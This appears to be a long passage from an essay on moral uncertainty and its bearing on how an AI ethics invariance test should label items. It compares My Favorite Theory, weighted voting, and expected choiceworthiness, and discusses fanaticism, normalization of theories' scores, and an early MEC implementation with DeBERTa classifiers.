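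Gustafsson and Torpman answer that we should treat two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if we are certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different things. By this standard, the happiness and preference versions are almost certainly different theories, so deontology may be the most probable theory. But deontologists and virtue ethicists also disagree among themselves, and once we divide every theory this finely, nobody can say which version has the most credence.

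MacAskill and colleagues think this problem is fatal to the rule. They describe Tracy, who is almost certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She is unsure exactly how much more, so she gives 1% credence to each of 98 versions. She gives the remaining 2% to utilitarianism, which makes it her most probable theory. She must choose between a larger total benefit, unequally distributed, and a slightly smaller one, equally distributed. All 98 versions favor the equal distribution, but under the rule she must follow utilitarianism and choose the larger total.

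Gustafsson replies that the objection may rest on the assumption that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right. In that case, it relies on my favorite option, which has serious problems of its own. Or it may rest on the assumption that the 98 versions belong together. If they do, there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and a defender of my favorite theory can use it. This reply shows that the objection is not conclusive, but it doesn't supply the grouping that a test-maker needs before labeling any items.

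If two theories count as the same whenever they agree on every item in the test, a single new item could change the labels on all the others. Suppose the two consequentialist versions agree on 199 items, so that consequentialism is the most probable theory. The test-maker then adds an item about a comforting illusion, on which they disagree. Consequentialism now counts as two theories with a probability of 0.20 each. If the deontologists still agree with one another, deontology becomes the most probable theory and determines the labels for the whole test.

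### Problems with the vote

My favorite option avoids this problem, because splitting a theory does not change the total credence behind an option. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the result depends on how we divide the options. Suppose the agent who made the promise can go straight to the appointment, or phone for help for the stranger and arrive a little late. Deontology (0.35) favors going straight there, virtue ethics (0.25) favors phoning first, and consequentialism (0.40) still favors staying to help, so staying now wins. If all three theories favor staying when there is no promise, the label changes from "relevant" to "irrelevant", because the 0.60 credence in favor of keeping the promise is now split between two options.

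The vote can also go around in a circle. MacAskill and Ord give the example of Ursula, who has almost equal credence in three theories:

| Theory | Credence | Options, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| T₁ | 0.33 | A, A′, C, B |
| T₂ | 0.33 | C, B, A, A′ |
| T₃ | 0.34 | B, A, A′, C |

Ursula starts with A. Two of the three theories favor swapping it for B, so she does. For the same reason, she then swaps B for C and C for A′, which is worse than A on every theory. A circle like this does not affect the label on any single item with two options. But if a tester also checked whether a model's choices form a consistent ranking, a model that followed the vote perfectly would fail.

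### Gustafsson's sequential argument

Gustafsson and Torpman defended My Favorite Theory partly because, unlike the weighted vote, it does not lead people to choose in cycles. In *Second Thoughts*, Gustafsson gives up the rule because it has a related fault.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of two theories, T₁ and T₂. A new article contains a strong argument for one of them, but the agent does not yet know which. Reading it will raise the agent's credence in that theory to 1/2 + ε, where ε is more than 0 and less than 1/4. The agent will then choose between two options, Up and Down, whose values depend on which theory the article favors:

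| Article favors | Option | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T₁ | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T₂ | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T₂ | Down | 4 | 4 |

Someone who follows my favorite theory will go Up in either case, because Up is always better on the theory that the article favors. Now consider how good this plan looks before the agent reads the article, supposing that T₁ is true. The probability that the article favors T₁ is then

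P(favors T₁ | T₁) = P(T₁ | favors T₁) · P(favors T₁) / P(T₁) = (1/2 + ε) · (1/2) / (1/2) = 1/2 + ε.

The expected value of always going Up is therefore

(1/2 + ε) · 5 + (1/2 − ε) · 1 = 3 + 4ε.

Always going Down has a value of 4, which is higher because ε is less than 1/4. If ε is 0.1, for example, the two values are 3.4 and 4. The calculation for T₂ is the same. So the agent can know in advance that the rule will lead to a plan with a lower expected value than an available alternative, whichever theory is true.

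This argument only requires comparing plans within each theory, unlike the objection about stakes, which requires comparing values on T₁ with values on T₂. The rule does badly because going Up gains 1 on the favorite theory and loses 3 on the other, and the agent does not know which theory will be the favorite.

One response is to choose a plan at the start and stick to it. Neither theory would then choose the plan of always going Up, since each theory prefers going Up only when the article favors that theory. Gustafsson objects that an agent who sticks to the plan must ignore the new moral argument, and that there is no reason for the agent's credences at one moment to govern all later choices.

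Making the values depend on what the article says may also seem contrived, so Gustafsson gives another version in which a random event after the reading decides which theory has more at stake. The agent can take an option worth 6 on both theories or one worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the random event determines which theory gets the 7. Following the favorite theory has an expected value of 5 + 3ε on each theory, which is less than 6 if ε is below 1/3.

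The argument also applies to my favorite option, which always agrees with my favorite theory when there are only two theories and two options. It applies to the Borda rule, which scores an option by how many others it beats on each theory, and to methods that normalize each theory's scores using only the options available at the time. Gustafsson thinks the problem is general. If we cannot compare stakes, all we know about each choice is that two theories disagree and one is slightly more probable, so it is hard to see what we could do except follow the more probable one. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem if the agent keeps the same exchange rate between the theories throughout, even if the rate is arbitrary.

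### Does the argument apply to a set of labels?

This objection does not apply to my favorite theory if the test-maker uses one set of credences for the whole test. All the labels then come from one theory, and no other set of labels is more accurate according to that theory.

Even with fixed credences, the weighted vote can produce a set of labels that is worse on every theory than another set. In the three-item test above, each theory conflicts with one of the vote's labels. Suppose that, on each theory, the label it conflicts with is three times as important as either of the others. If we reverse all three labels, then on each theory two labels worth 1 each become wrong and one worth 3 becomes right, so the reversed set is better on every theory. This cannot happen if every label is equally important on every theory, because each of the vote's labels has more than half of the credence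 behind it. But wrong labels are unlikely to be equally bad, since a wrong label on killing could do far more damage than one on a donor's motives.

Gustafsson's original argument applies when a test-maker plans to relabel the test as their credences change. Suppose two theories with equal credence disagree about an item, and the test-maker will decide how to handle it after reading the article. On each theory, the right label is worth 5, leaving the item out is worth 4 and the wrong label is worth 1. Labeling by the favorite theory again has an expected value of 3 + 4ε on each theory, so a plan to leave the item out is better on both. This result depends on a wrong label being much worse than a missing one. If leaving the item out were worth only 3, halfway between the right label and the wrong one, labeling by the favorite theory would be better on both theories.

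## Labeling by expected choiceworthiness

My favorite theory and the weighted vote both ignore how strongly each theory supports an option. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) takes this into account. For each option x, the test-maker multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory t by the credence in that theory and adds up the results:

EC(x) = Σ c(t) · CWₜ(x), over all theories t.

The option with the highest total wins, and the label is "relevant" if the winner changes.

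Adding the scores makes sense only if a point on one theory is worth as much as a point on another. Assuming this holds for the invented scores in the appointment item, the totals for keeping the appointment (K) and helping the stranger (H) are as follows.

| Credence × score | K, promise | H, promise | K, no promise | H, no promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism (0.40) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
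| Deontology (0.35) | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Virtue ethics (0.25) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 4.6 |

Keeping the appointment has higher expected choiceworthiness than helping if the agent made a promise (6.6 to 3.4), and lower if not (2.6 to 4.6). The promise is labeled "relevant" because it changes which option scores higher.

The weighted vote gave the same label, but MEC's label depends mostly on deontology's 10-point preference for keeping the promise. Suppose the test-maker lowers the credence in deontology to 0.05 and divides the rest between the other two theories in the same proportions as before. Consequentialism would then have a credence of about 0.58, so helping would win the vote in both versions and the promise would become "irrelevant". Under MEC, the promise would stay "relevant" until the credence in deontology fell below about 0.044.

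### Labels that go against the theories

MEC can label a feature "relevant" even if it changes no theory's verdict. In the Susan case, a doctor has one dose of a drug for two patients, a human and a chimpanzee, and the feature is whether half a dose works. If it does, splitting the drug scores 49 on one view and 98 on the other, for an average of 73.5. If it does not, splitting scores 0. Giving the whole dose to either patient averages 50. MEC therefore labels the feature "relevant", while my favorite theory and the weighted vote label it "irrelevant".

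The reverse can happen with distance. MacAskill and colleagues consider how confident someone must be in Peter Singer's argument before MEC requires them to spend $3,200 on saving a distant child. They think it would be wrong to keep that sum even if spending it gave only a one-in-ten chance of saving a child drowning nearby. So if Singer is right, keeping the money is at least ten times as bad as giving it away would be if he is wrong. A credence of about 0.1 in Singer's view is then enough for MEC to require the donation. The intuition is less certain when the chance is one in a hundred, so MEC may permit someone with a credence below 0.01 to keep the money.

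Suppose a test-maker has a credence of 0.9 that distance matters and 0.1 that it does not. The agent should still save the child in both versions of the distance item, so the label is "irrelevant". This label means only that distance should not change what an uncertain person does.

### The analogy with uncertainty about facts

The main argument for MEC compares moral uncertainty with ordinary uncertainty about facts. Kaczmarek and Lloyd introduce it in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options* with a well-known puzzle. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts, and a rescuer has no idea which. Blocking the right shaft against a flood will save all of them, blocking the wrong one will save none, and blocking neither will save 90. The expected number of survivors is 50 for blocking either shaft and 90 for doing nothing. So doing nothing seems right, even though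 the rescuer knows that blocking one of the shafts would be better. Susan is in a similar position, except that she is uncertain between two moral views rather than two shafts.

The argument's two premises are that the right way to handle uncertainty about facts is to maximize expected value, and that we should handle moral uncertainty the same way. Makins (2025) supports the second premise in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, pointing out that we do not use different decision theories for the weather, elections and financial markets, so we would need a reason to use a different one for ethics.

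One possible reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from empirical uncertainty is that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, while empirical facts, such as whether it rains, could have been. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but someone who has not worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is 7. They also describe Sophie, who is sure that she should not eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She does not know whether she is unsure about what chickens experience, which is an empirical question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of uncertainty required different treatment, she might have to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems bizarre.

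*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) reaches a similar rule without the analogy. It assumes that the decision-maker and every theory rank gambles consistently, and that the decision-maker follows the theories whenever they all agree. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the decision-maker must then act as if maximizing a weighted sum of the theories' scores, with the same weights in every choice. This counts against the weighted vote, which can produce a set of labels that is worse than another set according to every theory. But it does not single out MEC. My Favorite Theory also maximizes a weighted sum, with a weight of 1 on one theory and 0 on the others. We still need something like the analogy to show that the weights should be the credences.

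### Is there a norm for moral uncertainty?

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, rejects the second premise. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains syrup but might contain arsenic. Martha is almost certain that eating steak is permissible, and she is right. Both have a safe alternative. Weatherson thinks that it would be seriously wrong for Carla to use the bottle but not wrong for Martha to eat the steak, and admits that this is not very intuitive.

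Weatherson argues against the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. The principle would make ordinary moral doubt incoherent. Suppose Martha is sure of the principle and sure that she may eat vegetables. If she has any doubt about whether she may eat steak, she can deduce that eating it is wrong, so she cannot remain almost certain that it is permissible.

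This argument does not refute MEC. MacAskill and colleagues ask which option is "appropriate", meaning the one a rational and conscientious person with the same beliefs would prefer. An inappropriate option need not be wrong. Weatherson anticipates such replies but suspects their appeal comes from the incoherent principle. MEC also requires less caution than that principle, because what the agent would give up can outweigh a small chance of wrongdoing.

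Weatherson's other objection is about motives. Carla can leave out the syrup because she cares about the people who will eat the cake. If Martha gives up steak only because it might be wrong, she seems to care about avoiding wrongdoing as such, which Weatherson, following Michael Smith, calls moral fetishism. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person cares both about doing right and about the things that make actions right, such as keeping promises. Someone who did not care at all about doing right would have no motive to start caring about animals after discovering that they matter. An invariance test scores verdicts rather than motives, so this objection matters less for labels than for people.

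In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) considers someone who is 90% sure that an action is required and that omitting it would be a minor wrong, but 10% confident that the action is deeply wrong. Under MEC, this person should refrain if the deep wrong is more than nine times as bad as the minor one. Harman thinks the person should do whatever morality actually requires. She argues that denying this wrongly implies that people are blameless when they do terrible things because they sincerely hold a false moral view.

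MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse. Susan is blameless because she considered all the available evidence and arguments and still could not tell which view was right. Sepielli (2017) avoids Harman's conclusion by basing the norm on how probable the evidence makes a moral claim, rather than on how confident someone is.

In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel (2025) quotes another reason, from Brian Hedden, to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Some facts about the world may be impossible to discover, but moral facts are accessible in principle, so ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. Van de Poel replies that moral facts may still be inaccessible in practice, even to someone who takes morality seriously. The bet on π supports this reply. Anyone with a computer could look up the digit, but a person who has to bet now must still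 settle on a price. In *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, Field also uses cases like the one about the miners to argue that the difference between moral and factual uncertainty is only apparent.

If Weatherson, Harman and Hedden are right, there is no separate standard for how a morally uncertain person should behave, so a test cannot measure whether a model meets one. A credence-weighted label would then be only a guess at the label the true moral theory implies.

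MEC also faces a threat of regress, because a test-maker may be unsure whether it is the right method. In the appointment item, the "my favorite theory" method labels the promise "irrelevant" and MEC labels it "relevant", so we seem to need a further rule for choosing between them. MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody is uncertain at every level, so a person can follow the first rule they do not doubt. This shows that the regress stops, but two careful test-makers might still stop at different rules.

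### Reasons and optional actions

Van de Poel objects that MEC does not let people justify their decisions. In one example, a government is uncertain between a utilitarian, a social justice and a libertarian view of pandemic policy. A full lockdown has an expected choiceworthiness of 31, while a partial lockdown and no lockdown each have 26. If citizens asked why they had to stay at home, the government could show this calculation, but it could not explain how the three views' reasons combine to support the lockdown.

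A developer whose model failed the distance item could make the same complaint. The test-maker would answer that 0.1 × 10 is more than 0.9 × 1, without saying anything about distance. Publishing each theory's reasons next to the label would help, but it would not fully answer van de Poel, especially in cases like Susan's, where neither view supports splitting the drug.

MEC also conflicts with the common view that some good actions are optional. Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe someone who can save five strangers from a runaway trolley by putting their own legs in its path. According to common sense, this is admirable but not required. But MEC requires one option or the other unless they happen to tie, even if the agent is confident in common-sense morality.

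Kaczmarek and Lloyd distinguish the *requiring* strength of a reason from its *justifying* strength. An option is permissible if the justifying reasons for it are at least as strong as the requiring reasons for any alternative. They give the reasons to save the five a requiring strength of 5 and the reasons to keep one's legs a justifying strength of 10, so refusing the sacrifice is permissible. With twelve people on the track, the requiring strength would presumably be about 12 and the sacrifice would become a duty.

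MEC can miss this difference. If the sacrifice is more choiceworthy under common sense even when it is optional, MEC favors it with both five people and twelve, so the number of people gets the label "irrelevant". A model that calls the sacrifice optional with five people and required with twelve would then fail the item, even though both answers match common sense.

### The cost of a wrong label

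A test-maker can also apply MEC to the choice of a label. Let p be the credence that the feature matters, a the cost of wrongly marking it "irrelevant", and b the cost of wrongly marking it "relevant". The expected costs of the two labels are pa and (1 − p)b, so the test-maker should mark the feature "irrelevant" only if pa < (1 − p)b, or equivalently

p < b / (a + b).

The credence that the promise is relevant to the verdict is 0.60. Let a be how bad it is to label a relevant promise "irrelevant", and b how bad it is to label an irrelevant promise "relevant". The test-maker should choose "irrelevant" only if b is more than 1.5 times a. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the label should be "relevant".

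The costs depend on how the tester uses the labels. If the tester drops "relevant" items from the invariance test, b may be much lower than a. If b is a quarter of a, for example, the tester should drop every item for which p is above 0.2. If the tester instead keeps these items and fails any model that gives the same verdict twice, b is higher, which raises the threshold.

This rule can contradict the labels we get by applying MEC to the verdicts. In the distance item, p is 0.9, so the label should be "relevant" unless b is more than nine times a. In Susan's item, p is 0, so the label should be "irrelevant". Comparing the weighted verdicts gave the opposite label in both cases. The rule based on p, a and b is better suited to testing whether models detect what actually matters, while comparing weighted verdicts is better suited to testing whether they behave as an uncertain person should.

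Using a single a and a single b also assumes that each mistake is equally bad whichever theory is true. Suppose wrongly marking the promise "irrelevant" carries a loss of 3 if deontology is correct and 1 if virtue ethics is. The expected loss from marking it "irrelevant" is 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.30, and the expected loss from marking it "relevant" is 0.40b. The test-maker should then mark it "irrelevant" only if b is above 3.25.

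Leaving an item out may be better than either label. If a wrong label counts as a loss of 4 and a missing one as a loss of 1, the expected loss for the promise is 2.4 for "irrelevant", 1.6 for "relevant" and 1 for leaving it out. With these losses, the test-maker should omit every feature for which p is between 0.25 and 0.75. But these are the most contested features, and the point of weighting theories was to test them. If a missing label counted as a loss of 2 or more, leaving an item out would never be better than using the more probable label.

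### An early implementation

In 2023, Takeshita and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet implemented MEC in a moral AI system, and they built one. Their system evaluates actions and does not produce relevance labels, but it shows the results of calculating the scores with language models instead of making them up.

Takeshita and colleagues trained three copies of DeBERTa-v3, a text classifier that is small by today's standards, on ETHICS. The utilitarian model scores how pleasant a situation is. The deontological model estimates the probability that an action is permissible for a human being. The virtue model picks which of 695 character traits best fits the action, and a separate dictionary rates how positive that trait is. They rescaled the three scores before adding them up.

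They then tested the models on short examples from the commonsense part of ETHICS, where random guessing would be right half the time. The deontological model matched 71.5% of the labels, the utilitarian model 76.5% and the virtue model 77.1%. The MEC combination matched 82.3%.

Combining several imperfect classifiers usually improves accuracy, because they make different mistakes. Takeshita and colleagues called MEC an ensemble and expected it to do better for this reason, but they did not report how a simple average or majority vote would have done. If the three models made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 84.5% of the time. Their mistakes were probably not independent, so MEC's 82.3% is about what we would expect from any reasonable way of combining them. With equal credences, MEC just averages the rescaled scores. Showing that MEC itself helps would require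 cases where much more is at stake according to a less probable theory, so that MEC and a vote give different answers.

It is also unclear whether agreement with common sense is the right goal. Takeshita and colleagues wanted to use moral theories partly because common sense may be mistaken, and they say the theory-based models should not agree with it perfectly. When the MEC combination disagrees with a commonsense label, it may have made a mistake or corrected one, but both count as errors in the accuracy figure. Most of the disagreements are probably the combination's mistakes, because the dataset avoids controversial topics. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about contested features. Takeshita and colleagues also used 1,000 commonsense training examples to set the utilitarian model's cutoff, so the comparison was not entirely independent of common sense.

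Takeshita and colleagues also asked three PhD students in philosophy to judge the system's rankings of pairs of actions. Four of the 20 pairs lacked enough context to judge. The students agreed with MEC on 14 of the other 16, and with Delphi, a model trained on a large collection of commonsense judgments, on 13. With so few pairs, the true rate of agreement with MEC could be from about 62% to 98%, and a difference of one pair does not show that MEC is better. All three students thought neither system would help an expert in ethics, because neither gave reasons for its answers. Takeshita and colleagues had hoped that showing each theory's output would serve as an explanation, but the students wanted to know why each theory gave the answer it did.

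### When an unlikely theory decides everything

MEC lets a theory with high stakes outweigh a more probable one. This is an advantage when it tells Susan to split the drug, but it can also give control to a theory that hardly anyone believes. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. Doug is 99% confident in utilitarianism, on which the lie scores 9.99. The remaining 1% is in an absolutist view on which lying is never permissible, whatever the consequences. If we represent this as a score of minus infinity, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is

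0.99 × 9.99 + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞,

while not lying scores 0. Doug should therefore let the ten people die, and the answer would be the same if his credence in absolutism were one in a billion. This problem is called *fanaticism*.

Now suppose the variant lets Doug save the same people with a statement that is misleading but literally true, which this absolutist permits. Doug should stay silent in the base version and speak in the variant, so literal falsehood gets the label "relevant", even though he is 99% confident in a theory on which it makes no difference. The absolutist view would decide the label in the same way for every item that tests whether lying matters, so these items would all get the labels a convinced absolutist would give them.

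Doug should presumably also have some credence in a second absolutist view, on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so MEC cannot rank them.

An unlikely theory can determine the result even with finite scores, which Makins calls *swamping*. Suppose three ordinary theories with a combined credence of 0.99 each favor helping a stranger by 8 points, whether or not the agent has promised to be elsewhere. Together they contribute 0.99 × 8 = 7.92 points in favor of helping. If a fourth theory with a credence of 0.01 assigns −1,000 to breaking a promise, it contributes 10 points against. The agent should then keep the promise, and the label changes to "relevant".

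MacAskill and colleagues discuss two responses from Jacob Ross (not W. D. Ross). One is to accept the strange conclusion, and the other is to say that nobody should have more than an infinitesimal credence in such theories. They reject the second because no evidence could ever change the mind of someone with zero credence, and even an infinitesimal credence seems overconfident when philosophers such as Kant, on some readings, have been absolutists. A test-maker can get the same effect as the second response by leaving absolutism off the list, but absolutists would then have no influence on labels about lying and killing.

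Their main reply is that the same problem affects uncertainty about facts. We should have some credence, for instance, that only churchgoers will enter an infinitely good heaven. They think that no wholly satisfactory solution exists, but that whatever works for such cases will probably work for moral uncertainty too. This reply defends treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, but it doesn't tell the test-maker how to label an item.

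They also suggest treating absolutism as a theory that ranks options but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. The test-maker would score its options by rank, as in the Borda rule, so that lying could not receive an infinite penalty. This prevents absolutism from overriding the other theories, but many absolutists would object that they do think lying is much worse than the alternatives.

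Another suggestion keeps the infinite difference but changes how we compare the theories. Doug's calculation assumes that saving a life matters equally on both theories, which makes lying infinitely worse on absolutism than on utilitarianism. We could instead assume that lying is equally bad on both. Saving a life would then matter infinitely more on utilitarianism than on absolutism, and Doug should lie. MacAskill and colleagues find the first comparison more natural but are not certain. If Doug divides his credence in utilitarianism between the two comparisons, even about 0.01% in the second is enough for MEC to recommend lying. It seems odd for ten lives to depend on such a small credence, even when the answer is intuitive.

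Makins would replace the theories' scores with the agent's own desires. For each theory, agents ask how much they would want each option if that theory were true, then average the answers, weighted by credence. Even supposing absolutism is true, agents do not have to care infinitely about lying, so they can avoid swamping. Makins presents this as an account of how people can best pursue what they want, and it allows them to care about morality as little as they like. It is a poor fit for an answer key because two test-makers with the same credences could label the promise differently if one of them cares less about keeping promises.

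A simpler remedy is to cap the difference any theory can make. If no theory may favor an option by more than 10 points, a theory with a credence of 0.01 can shift the comparison by at most 0.1 points. But the cap also removes differences between serious wrongs, since breaking an important promise and killing the friend could both reach the limit. Absolutists would also say the test-maker has replaced their theory with a milder one.

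## Comparing moral stakes across theories

A 10-point cap, like MEC itself, assumes that a point is worth the same on every theory. To see how much depends on this assumption, suppose the test-maker multiplies all of deontology's scores for the appointment by a positive factor k. With the promise, the lead of keeping the appointment (K) over helping the stranger (H) is then

0.35 · 10k + 0.25 · 2 − 0.40 · 2 = 3.5k − 0.3.

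This is positive only if k is above about 0.086. Below that, MEC favors helping with or without the promise, so the label changes from "relevant" to "irrelevant". But deontologists could accept any value of k, because multiplying all their scores by the same factor doesn't change what they believe about the case.

### Why the scores may share no unit

MacAskill and colleagues explain how a theory can have scores at all. Suppose a utilitarian thinks that saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving two others and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The step from saving nobody to saving one person is then as large as the step from saving one to saving two. If a theory ranks all such gambles consistently, we can give its options numbers, but only the relative sizes of the differences mean anything. If the function CW represents the theory, so does

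CW′(x) = k · CW(x) + c, for any k above 0 and any c.

MEC's ranking can depend on the factor k but never on the constant c. A theory's own ranking of options and gambles does not determine which k to use.

Using something two theories agree on as a common measure doesn't always give a fixed exchange rate between them. MacAskill and colleagues show that this method fails even for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, because the rate can depend on the age of the people affected. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each. On both theories, saving both women is exactly twice as good as saving one. Suppose also that the prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If the women are 16, saving one of them adds 9 points on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian point equals 9 utilitarian points. If they are 64, saving one adds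 9 points on utilitarianism and √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian point equals about 16.5 utilitarian points.

Makins calls this the Scale Problem and distinguishes it from the Reference Problem, which arises when theories differ on what makes an option worth choosing. For example, a consequentialist counts welfare while a deontologist considers duties, and they have no third theory for converting welfare into duties or the reverse. The appointment item has both problems.

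### Theories that only rank

Some theories may not have meaningful scores. MacAskill and colleagues think Kant's is plausibly one of them. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but they see no sense in asking which gap is larger. Makins points out that the Ten Commandments do not even rank the things they forbid.

Carr calls this the hard problem in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*. The "easy" problem is that theories lack a common unit, and it already has several promising solutions. Carr also doubts that a credible theory could only rank options. Suppose the options are to donate $5,000 to a malaria charity, donate $4,999, or bomb a school. A theory that only ranked them could not imply that donating $4,999 is slightly worse than donating $5,000, while bombing the school is far worse than either.

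For theories that do only rank, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule. Each option's score on a theory is

B(x) = (number of options ranked below x) − (number ranked above x),

and the decision-maker weights these scores by credence. In their example, Julia is a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit.

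| Theory | Credence | Options, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | Convict, retrial, acquit |
| Common-sense morality | 0.34 | Retrial, acquit, convict |
| Deontology | 0.31 | Acquit, retrial, convict |

She should convict under both My Favorite Theory and the weighted vote. A retrial has the highest weighted Borda score, at 0.68, compared with −0.08 for acquitting and −0.60 for convicting. It seems the better answer, since every theory ranks it first or second.

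Carr objects to scoring a ranking in this way because it treats the steps between neighboring options as equal, which the theory does not imply. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, also uses equal steps, and replies that a theory without intervals gives no reason to prefer any other set of intervals. This is a good reply if the theory must have a single set of scores. But Carr allows a theory's scores to be indefinite, and represents such a theory by a set of scorings that are all compatible with it. Under one possible rule, an option is permissible if it scores highest on at least one of them.

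Suppose deontology only ranks the two options in the appointment case, while the other theories keep their scores and share a unit. With the promise, the strength of deontology's preference for keeping the appointment could be any positive number. Keeping it wins if that number is above about 0.86, and helping wins if it is lower, so both are permissible. Without the promise, only helping is permissible. The promise therefore changes what is permissible, but a tester could not fail a model on this item for saying "help" both times or for changing its answer, since neither is a mistake. Carr accepts that such rules are extremely permissive about theories that really do only rank options.

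When two theories are both indefinite, someone must also decide how to pair the scorings of one with the scorings of the other. Carr describes two equally probable theories with two scorings each. If we pair the scorings one way, option A beats option B 4.5 to 1 on the first pair and loses 0 to 2 on the second, so both options are permissible. If we pair them the other way, A wins 2.5 to 1.5 and 2 to 1.5, so only A is permissible. It is hard to see what moral fact could make one pairing correct.

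Carr prefers to stop comparing whole theories. People can instead put their credences in local claims that they define relative to one another, such as that an act is "not okay, though not evil" or "downright monstrous". For the appointment, a test-maker might assign credences to the claims that breaking the promise is much worse, slightly worse, or slightly better than leaving the stranger without help. This avoids the problem of units, since each claim already includes a comparison of the options. But readers could no longer check the label by asking what a consequentialist or a deontologist thinks of the case.

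### Giving each theory an equal say

Where theories have scores but no common unit, MacAskill and colleagues aim to give each theory *equal say*, so that its influence depends only on its credence. *Normalization* is the rescaling of each theory's scores so that we can add them together. The main proposals are:

| Method | Rescaled score of option x |
|---|---|
| Equal range | (CW(x) − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score) |
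| Equal variance | (CW(x) − mean score) / σ |
| Fixed sum | s · CW(x) / (sum of all the scores), with no negative scores |

Here σ is the standard deviation of the theory's scores, and s is the number of points that can be distributed under each theory.

Ted Lockhart proposed equal range as a principle of fair competition among theories. Sepielli objected that it was arbitrary to equalize the best and worst options, rather than, say, the best and the average. He also pointed out that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. MacAskill and colleagues agree that we cannot learn from fairness how theories really compare. But they think that if there is no fact about how theories compare, we still need a way to decide that is not biased toward one theory.

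They argue that equal range fails by this standard. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism on which the best option is saving 10 billion lives and the worst is forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. Their other 0.01 is in an absolutist view that divides all options into permissible and wrong, with little difference within each group. Applied over all possible options, equal range makes one lie as bad on the absolutist view as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. It therefore forbids this person from lying to a murderer at the door to save their family. Equal variance gives the absolutist view a much smaller range, because so many of its options are at one extreme or the other.

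MacAskill and colleagues also give two general arguments for equal variance, a method they call *variance voting*. The first is that a theory that scores every option the same has no influence on any decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by the distance from its scores to the nearest uniform set. If we plot the scores for n options as a point in n dimensions, that distance is √n · σ. In the promise example, it is about 1.4 for consequentialism, which scores the options 4 and 6, and 7.1 for deontology, which scores them 10 and 0. The original scores therefore give deontology five times as much influence for the same credence, and dividing by σ removes the difference.

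The second argument is based on the idea of voting power. Before we know how credence is divided among the theories, a tiny increase in credence in any one theory should improve the expected decision by the same amount, measured by that theory's own standard. MacAskill and colleagues report a proof by Owen Cotton-Barratt that only equal variance achieves this.

The first argument depends on using straight-line distance. Adding up the absolute differences instead of squaring them would give another rescaling method with a similar claim to fairness. The second argument is harder to dismiss, but it too shows only what giving theories equal influence requires. A test-maker who thinks that more really is at stake on some theories has no reason to want equal influence.

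Leicht prefers the fixed sum, under which each theory distributes the same number of points, because it still allows some differences in stakes. In one example, the choice is between a world with a trillion people at a welfare level of 100 and a world with a hundred people at 101. Total utilitarianism gives nearly all of its 100 points to the larger world, while average utilitarianism gives 49.75 to the larger world and 50.25 to the smaller one. A credence of about 0.005 in total utilitarianism would be enough to favor the larger world.

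However, the fixed sum depends on where each theory's zero point is. In the appointment case with the promise, with s set to 1, keeping the promise wins by 0.66 to 0.34. If we subtract 4 from all of consequentialism's scores and add 10 to all of virtue ethics', neither theory's preferences change, but helping now wins by about 0.52 to 0.48 and the promise becomes "irrelevant". Leicht thinks that few theories lack a natural zero, and that the choice of scores can represent the stakes for those that do. In practice the test-maker would choose those scores and could therefore decide the label.

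### Are some comparisons simply true?

MacAskill and colleagues give theories equal variance only when the theories cannot be compared, and they think many can be. Suppose one form of utilitarianism counts only humans, and another also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. Under the first, a world with 100 humans scores 100, and adding 800 animals does not change the score. Under the second, adding the animals raises the score from 100 to 500. The natural reading is that both views value humans equally. But if we rescale both to the same range, from 0 to 100, the world with only the 100 humans scores 20 under the second view, which would imply that this view values humans less because it also values animals.

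They also argue that two theories can rank all options and gambles identically even though more is at stake on one of them. Suppose a woman used to think that her family's welfare counted for more than that of strangers, and now thinks that everyone's counts equally. She may have decided that family ties never added any value, or that she should regard everyone as family. Her choices would be the same on both views, but strangers matter more on the second than on the first. A method that uses only the pattern of a theory's scores cannot detect this difference.

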